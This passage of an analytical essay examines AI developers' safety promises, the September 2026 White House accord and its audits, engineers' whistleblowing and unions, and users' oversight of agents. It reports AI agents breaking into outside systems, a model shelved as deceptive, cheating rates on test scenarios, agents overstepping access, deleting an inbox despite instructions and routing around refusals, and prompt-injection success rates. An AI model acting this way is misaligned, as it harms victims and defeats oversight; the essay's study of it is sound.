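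In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated five developers on how well they managed risk. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute also rated Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but it placed Meta well below Google DeepMind, whereas SaferAI placed Meta slightly above.

Both ratings also predate the summer of 2026, when several of these companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. A developer with a good framework could still fail to prevent such break-ins, and the developers whose models were involved included those with the two highest grades.

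### The accord of September 2026

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. These break-ins led to the newest set of promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia.

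Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly proposed the accord and circulated the draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but that neither company signed. Both companies had scored higher than Nvidia in Wang and colleagues' study, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies are careful.

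Under the accord, each company makes four commitments:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring works.
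4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

A developer could keep all four commitments and still fail to prevent harm. Suppose it installs a program that raises an alarm whenever an AI agent under test connects to the internet. The internal team and the auditor both confirm that the alarm works, and the board committee reads their reports. Then an agent does damage through a partner company's private network, which the program was never designed to watch. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do.

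The accord has no penalties and at first had no dates, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

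The dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
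| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping the accord |

The deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is, but they are less demanding than they look. Companies have to hire an auditor by a certain date, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators in their offices by November, so they may be able to meet the first deadline by doing little more than signing a contract.

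After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise enough for everyone to tell when a company had kept them, tailored to what each company does, and open to public checking. The accord does poorly on all three. It doesn't define independence, so a company could presumably hire an auditor that gets most of its income from that company. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same commitments as OpenAI. No company has to publish its auditor's findings, or even tell the public that an audit went badly.

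In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments, calls the accord's terms on auditing a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor wants rules that would protect firms that do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". Both would gain from stricter rules, but the record of Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests that their concerns are reasonable.

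### Promises under commercial pressure

Companies can form safety committees and publish frameworks without losing customers, so the test of their promises is whether they keep them when that means giving up a sale or falling behind a rival.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

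Anthropic had a genuine reason to hold Mythos back, although calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The restriction was short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

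Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Sam Altman said on television the next day that "pacing our progress" sometimes meant not training a model.

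The decision left OpenAI without a flagship product while competitors released theirs. But another badly behaved model might have hurt the company more than a delay. Its models had already hacked outside organisations, and it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of Altman's interview that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The gap lasted only weeks, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

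Anthropic is the clearest case of a company giving up a safety promise. In 2023 it pledged not to train more powerful models unless it could first show that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, the same week it refused to lift its limits on military use.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to Time magazine by saying that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors pressed on. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The company would still consider delaying development if it believed it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish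 regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic is describing the position of developer A, which is careful while developer B rushes. The argument is serious, and other people call for binding law for the same reason.

Critics reply that Anthropic knew about competition in 2023. A promise to pause requires a sacrifice from a company only when rivals are close behind, so a version that applies mainly when Anthropic is ahead no longer covers the situation people wanted it for. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of the policy, also told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In a November statement, the Center for AI Safety accused the company of "quietly" weakening its pledges. The pledge is certainly weaker, but Anthropic did explain the change to a national magazine.

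Anthropic was also among the companies that promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own limits. They made no exception for cases where a rival pressed on. Anthropic might answer that it hasn't broken the promise because it sets the limits itself. That is true, and it suggests that the Seoul promise held the signatories to little.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

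Such a delay means either that the company's monitoring missed what its agent did or that the company noticed and waited to tell the victim, and neither is reassuring. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code wouldn't have required a report to Canberra, and a breach with minor effects might not have counted as serious. Still, paperwork is unlikely to explain why a report took roughly three months rather than five days.

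In the two cases of restraint, the company knew roughly what it was giving up. Anthropic could release a safer version of Mythos once it had built the safeguards, and OpenAI could train another model. A pause, by contrast, lasts until the safety problem is solved, which might take years, and the company could lose its position for good. Companies seem able to keep promises that cost them a few weeks or months of sales. Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits is an exception because it cost more, but it did not require the company to stop building models.

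These cases are also a biased sample, and they probably make developers look more cautious than they are. When a company shelves a model, it usually tells people or someone leaks it, but a company that releases a model despite doubts has a strong incentive not to disclose them.

### Companies' reports on themselves

Wang and colleagues relied entirely on what companies publish, and most ratings rely heavily on it. Anthropic's regular risk reports matter even more now because they partly replaced its promise to pause.

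METR checked one safety promise by reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The report covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because AI that helps build its successors could improve faster than people can test it. METR's review in November found that the report understated this speedup. In a separate assessment the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work.

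The error favored the company. Under Anthropic's policy, faster research brings it closer to a threshold that requires stronger precautions, so a low estimate postpones that expense. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research, and people who want to keep working may settle on the lower of two reasonable figures without noticing, so the error doesn't mean anyone lied.

METR could correct the report only because Anthropic had given it access to internal data. A reader who had only the published version could not have known that the figure was too low. Most companies' reports have had no comparable check, and Anthropic's is probably not the only one that needed it.

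Companies do publish things that embarrass them. Anthropic reported intrusions by its own models, and by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Such an admission is fairly good evidence that the event happened, since the company gains little by inventing it, but weaker evidence that nothing else happened. A company's overall conclusion that its risks are low deserves the least trust, because it depends on many small judgements that outsiders can't see and the company has a financial interest in the answer.

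### What the models do

One way around the problem is to test the models instead of relying on the companies' documents. Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI security testing, published such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated by breaking the rules of the task to get a result.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
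|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, and the differences between models are far too large to dismiss as noise. However, these rates come from test scenarios, and an agent that cheats in most of them may behave better in ordinary work. Cheating is also only one kind of bad behaviour.

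The model that OpenAI released after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had the lowest rate. This is consistent with the company having used the delay well, though Gray Swan's tests aren't the ones the shelved model failed.

Google's two results are the most useful for judging promises. Under the same framework and commitments, the company sells one model that cheats in 8% of runs and another that cheats in 63%, so a customer would learn very little about either from a grade for Google as a whole. A hospital that wants an agent to handle patients' records needs to know how that particular model behaves, and none of the promises made since 2023 requires a developer to give it that information in a form it could compare with a competitor's.

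A shared minimum standard would change that. If developers agreed that no agent should handle other people's accounts unless it cheated in fewer than 5% of runs on a common set of tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would qualify based on these figures and the other three would not. Someone would have to keep the tests secret and replace them often, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

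All five models come from companies that signed the September accord, and by 31 January each company is supposed to have minimum standards for its safety controls. The White House calls these "minimum internal standards", so each company writes its own. Under the published wording, xAI or Google could choose a minimum that its worst model already meets.

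## Can engineers hold their employers to safety?

If a developer set its minimum standards too low, its own engineers would probably be the first to know.

Engineers' professional bodies have rules about reporting dangers. Members of the IEEE, an engineering association, promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose dangers promptly. The ACM, an association of computing professionals, treats the public good as the main consideration in its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*. The code's clause on avoiding harm requires engineers to report signs that a system is dangerous. If managers do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary, though the ACM warns that misguided reports can also cause harm.

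### Codes without a licence

The ACM revised its code of ethics in 2018, hoping to put computing on a par with professions such as medicine and law, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). But while a medical board can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, the ACM can only expel members, who can keep writing software. Many engineers never joined. American examiners offered a licensing exam in software engineering but dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it.

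A licence also protects the person who holds it. A doctor whose hospital orders a dangerous treatment can reply that obeying might end her career, and any colleague the hospital asks instead would run the same risk. A software engineer without a licence can't make that argument. In most of the United States, employers may dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the law seldom protects someone who refuses legal work because it might endanger strangers.

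Codes of ethics may not influence the people who read them. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 168 students and professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. Those told to consider the ACM code made much the same decisions as the rest. Objectors can still cite a code. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Everywhere, All at Once*, Grady Booch, a senior IBM scientist, cited his professional ethics when he signed the 2023 open letter that called, unsuccessfully, for a pause in AI research.

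### The problem of many hands

Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, so if it harms someone, no single person's work will seem to have caused the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s.

Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that excuses subordinates who knew more than the boss did. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because then no individual is held responsible. He wanted to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. He didn't accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same work.

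In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no noticeable difference by itself.

Thompson's approach most clearly supports a duty to speak up. Building a dangerous model may take hundreds of people, but perhaps only three know about a particular flaw, and any of them can report it. Parfit's argument supports a duty to refuse when the project itself is wrong.

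However, an engineer who refuses alone seldom stops a project. Suppose a project has 60 engineers and needs only 50. Ten can refuse without stopping it, but an eleventh refusal would. Each engineer will usually be right that her refusal would change nothing, unless she knows ten others will join her. Engineers who want to change the outcome therefore have to organise, as Young thought people in such systems should.

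### Objecting and refusing

Objecting inside the company is usually the easiest first step. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, so the decision did not commit it to turning down similar work in future.

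Employees who object may also risk losing their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Most of her former colleagues will have to decide whether to raise objections of their own without being able to know who is right.

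In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", which isolates a network from the internet. Google needed the feature to compete for secret military work, but Bloomberg reported that June that Google had postponed it. Nine people were enough to force this because they were hard to replace. Their refusal only delayed Google, which by April 2026 had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's isolated networks.

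### Letters to the boss

In the same year, about 4,000 Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and to promise never to build technology for war. At least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire in March 2019 and published principles that ruled out weapons, but not all military work.

The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that Palantir took over Maven after the protest at Google, and that Maven grew from a contract worth a few million dollars into a $13 billion business. Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025, citing global competition. The protest restrained Google for more than six years but didn't keep the technology from the Pentagon.

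In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google couldn't see what the Pentagon did on isolated networks, and so couldn't enforce any limits there. They sent the letter on a Monday, and Google signed a deal allowing such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

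The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but The Next Web regards this wording as advisory. The staff had much less leverage than in 2018. About one employee in 20 signed the Maven letter, compared with roughly one in 300 this time. Far more money was at stake, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing.

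Google and OpenAI employees had tried a joint letter two months earlier, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the two military uses that Anthropic had refused, The Decoder reported. Nearly 900 people eventually signed, according to Fortune (2026).

The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)). OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic, and said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The letter may have made those limits harder to drop, but the companies didn't stand together.

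In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the general idea in statements that appear in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

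The statement made no demands of employers, so it is poor evidence of what staff can make them do. It did show worried engineers that a thousand others would publicly say they were worried too. But none of the four commitments in September's White House accord involves slowing down.

### Leaving and telling

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal in March 2026. OpenAI kept the deal.

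Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on electricity grids, achieved more, but not her main goal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She also published her employment agreement, which barred her for life from criticising DeepMind.

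Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). It is also considering changing the old ones. The military contracts are still in place. In Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), one of Liguori's colleagues said that even an unenforceable clause exists "to basically intimidate people".

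OpenAI had used a similar clause. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles: stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The industry didn't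 adopt the four principles as a common standard, and DeepMind's staff were still disputing their own clause more than two years later. California passed a whistleblower law for AI in 2025.

Engineers could not easily take safety concerns to the authorities because no American agency was responsible for AI safety. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. The complaint was based on securities law, not on the safety of OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had already dropped its non-disparagement terms.

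Press coverage can get a company to act faster than employee protests. In August 2025, the Guardian used leaked documents and inside sources to report that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel's military for over a year, and Microsoft fired several who occupied its president's office. In September, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud and AI services. The rest of its business with the Israeli military continued, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

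### A union at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to turn protest into lasting power by unionising. They began organising in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. In May 2026, staff who had joined the Communication Workers Union voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

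The talks failed to satisfy the staff. On 12 November, two unions asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to order a ballot whose result would bind the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The proposed union would represent at least 1,000 people.

Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want a contractual right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google says staff may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports Google, since it requires an employer to bargain with a union recognised in this way only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore lose the ballot and still decline to discuss its military contracts. But the law protects people from dismissal for union activity, which gives them more protection than signing a petition would.

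### What the law protects

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the gravest risks | Breaches of the act, or a danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
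| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Workers, including some contractors | Danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | AI company staff | Breaches of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public |

SB 53 wouldn't protect the engineer who found that a model gives unsafe advice about blood thinners if she reported it. The danger is too small to count as catastrophic, and assessing catastrophic risk may not be her job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. EU law would help her only if the flaw breached the AI Act. British law would probably protect her if she worked in London, and it overrides any gag clause that would stop a protected disclosure.

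The federal bill would cover her too. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and it also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned the government might have had no protection under current law, because the danger wasn't clearly illegal. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft would override state AI laws. Californians could then lose their protection unless the final law replaced it.

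These laws protect people who report a danger, usually to managers or officials. They give much less protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper, and none creates a general right to refuse lawful work. Even a protected whistleblower may struggle to prove why her employer fired her.

### Why staff stay quiet

About a third of those who signed Google's April letter withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Engineers who own company shares may also lose money by delaying a release, although once they can sell the shares, they can better afford to leave. Staff worry about layoffs too. In July 2026, more than 4,500 Google workers signed a demand for layoff protections, nearly eight times as many as had signed the April letter, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*.

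Some engineers stay in their jobs because they fear that a less careful person would replace them. This is a good reason only if managers act on their warnings, for example by delaying a release when a tester finds a fault. Without some limit, the same reasoning would justify staying in any job, so engineers can decide beforehand what would make them leave.

Employees can also lose influence over safety without leaving the company. In August 2026, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access and independence.

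The argument for confidentiality is harder to dismiss, because an engineer who published a way to make a model help with biological weapons could cause the harm she feared. She could safely give that evidence to a competent regulator, so the need for secrecy is also a reason to have one. It doesn't justify a lifelong ban on criticizing the company.

### When AI does the engineering

AI agents now write much of the code at the companies that build them, and *Pacing the Frontier* states that leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. An engineer who skims an agent's work knows less about it than one who wrote it herself. She may miss flaws and so fail to report them, and her managers can more easily tell her that she doesn't understand the system. But the few people who read the agents' logs may be the only witnesses when an agent breaks into another company's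 computers, so they have a stronger duty to speak up.

Automation will probably weaken engineers' bargaining power. In the project with 60 engineers, 11 refusals were enough to stop the work. If agents did enough of the work that the project needed only 20 engineers, 41 would have to refuse. For now, DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance.

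DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too. If they won a right to refuse work today, it would still bind Google after they became easier to replace, but it wouldn't help anyone the company no longer employed.

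## Can users and deploying organisations prevent harm?

Once a developer has released a model, other people decide where to run it and what to connect it to. For example, a hospital decides whether a radiologist must confirm what its X-ray system finds, and a man at home decides whether to give an AI agent access to his email. The hospital can prevent far more harm than the man can, although both are commonly called "users".

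### What each can know, control and afford

| | Deployer, such as a hospital | Individual user |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Can test the system on old cases with known answers and track its errors across thousands of patients | Sees one answer or permission request at a time and may never learn whether it was right |
| Control | Chooses the system, the data and accounts it can reach, who checks it and when to switch it off | Can refuse a request, change some settings or stop using the product |
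| Afford | Can pay for testing, training, security staff and a lawyer to negotiate the contract | Has a few minutes to spare and accepts the terms the developer wrote |

The legal categories don't quite match the division between users and deploying organisations. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, explains that the EU's AI Act treats anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority as a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A freelance translator who uses AI for paying clients could therefore be a deployer, just like a hospital with 5,000 staff, although she can't find out or afford much more than any other individual.

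The hospital's radiologist has some power to prevent harm because she can judge a scan for herself, but her employer decides whether she has five minutes or thirty seconds to do it.

### How much depends on the set-up

Hackers have used AI agents much more since September 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses. A forgotten digital key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

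This is good evidence that organisations can prevent harm, whether or not they use AI themselves. It is much weaker evidence that individuals can, since a patient can't update her hospital's servers. The NCSC described what organisations could do, but the attacks succeeded because many hadn't done it. Its finding also may not hold for long, because today's attack tools are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, while the agency warns that later ones may be stealthier.

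Organisations that run their own agents can also decide what those agents have access to. The NCSC and its partners in four other countries warn them against giving agents excessively broad access to data and outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three near misses at the company, all of which an automated check stopped. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster of computers runs its software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried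 to use a role with full control of the account. An agent without access to the public internet or to administrator roles could not have attempted the first or the third.

Individuals now also have to choose how much access to give personal agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only a sentence in a conversation, so nothing enforced it. If she had connected the agent to a copy of the inbox, or withheld its permission to delete, the same mistake would have done no damage.

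Settings also affect how well an agent resists attackers. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic hired a firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each, with goals such as financial fraud and stealing data. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attempts succeeded when the model had full access and just under 6% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's equivalent check, and very few succeeded without it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the comparison with its rival. That interest is less of a concern when comparing the two settings of the OpenAI model, where the results suggest that a user can cut the risk by about two thirds by choosing the safer setting.

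### Checking the answers

Users can prevent harm from bad advice only if they notice that it is bad. Researchers have repeatedly measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, in people using language models.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave logic puzzles to 1,372 people, some of whom could ask an AI assistant for help. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first of their three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when it was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done raised the share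 of faulty advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted more than half of it.

People may not try their hardest on puzzles in an online experiment, so studies of professionals are better evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the bad advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of them.

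AI can still make doctors more accurate on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers.

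Doctors abandoned correct answers more often when the AI's sources seemed to support its mistake. In cases where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, doctors switched to a wrong answer in 2 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, and in 15 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and a doctor who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, these doctors had followed the common advice to guard against AI errors by checking the sources.

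Experience offers users some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

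People in one experiment learned whether to trust an AI assistant only when they found out the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of five questions with an assistant. For some, it argued for the right answer on each of the first four questions, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people were told the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they weren't told, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

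The researchers had told the assistant to be persuasive and allowed it to make things up, instructions that ordinary products aren't given. Even so, the result explains much of the difference between a deployer and an individual user. A hospital can compare its X-ray system's findings with later biopsies and tell its radiologists where the system goes wrong. The man who asked a pharmacy's chatbot about his mother's painkiller learns of a mistake only if she bleeds, and if she doesn't, he may trust the next answer more.

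### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent often asks for permission before acting on a user's behalf. This seems to offer stronger protection than a chat window does, because the user can stop a mistake before it happens.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive person would approve even more if only one request in a thousand were dangerous. The company's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

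Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But real users don't seem very careful either, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

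*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and computer files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains. Refusing a request may not be enough either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent try another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

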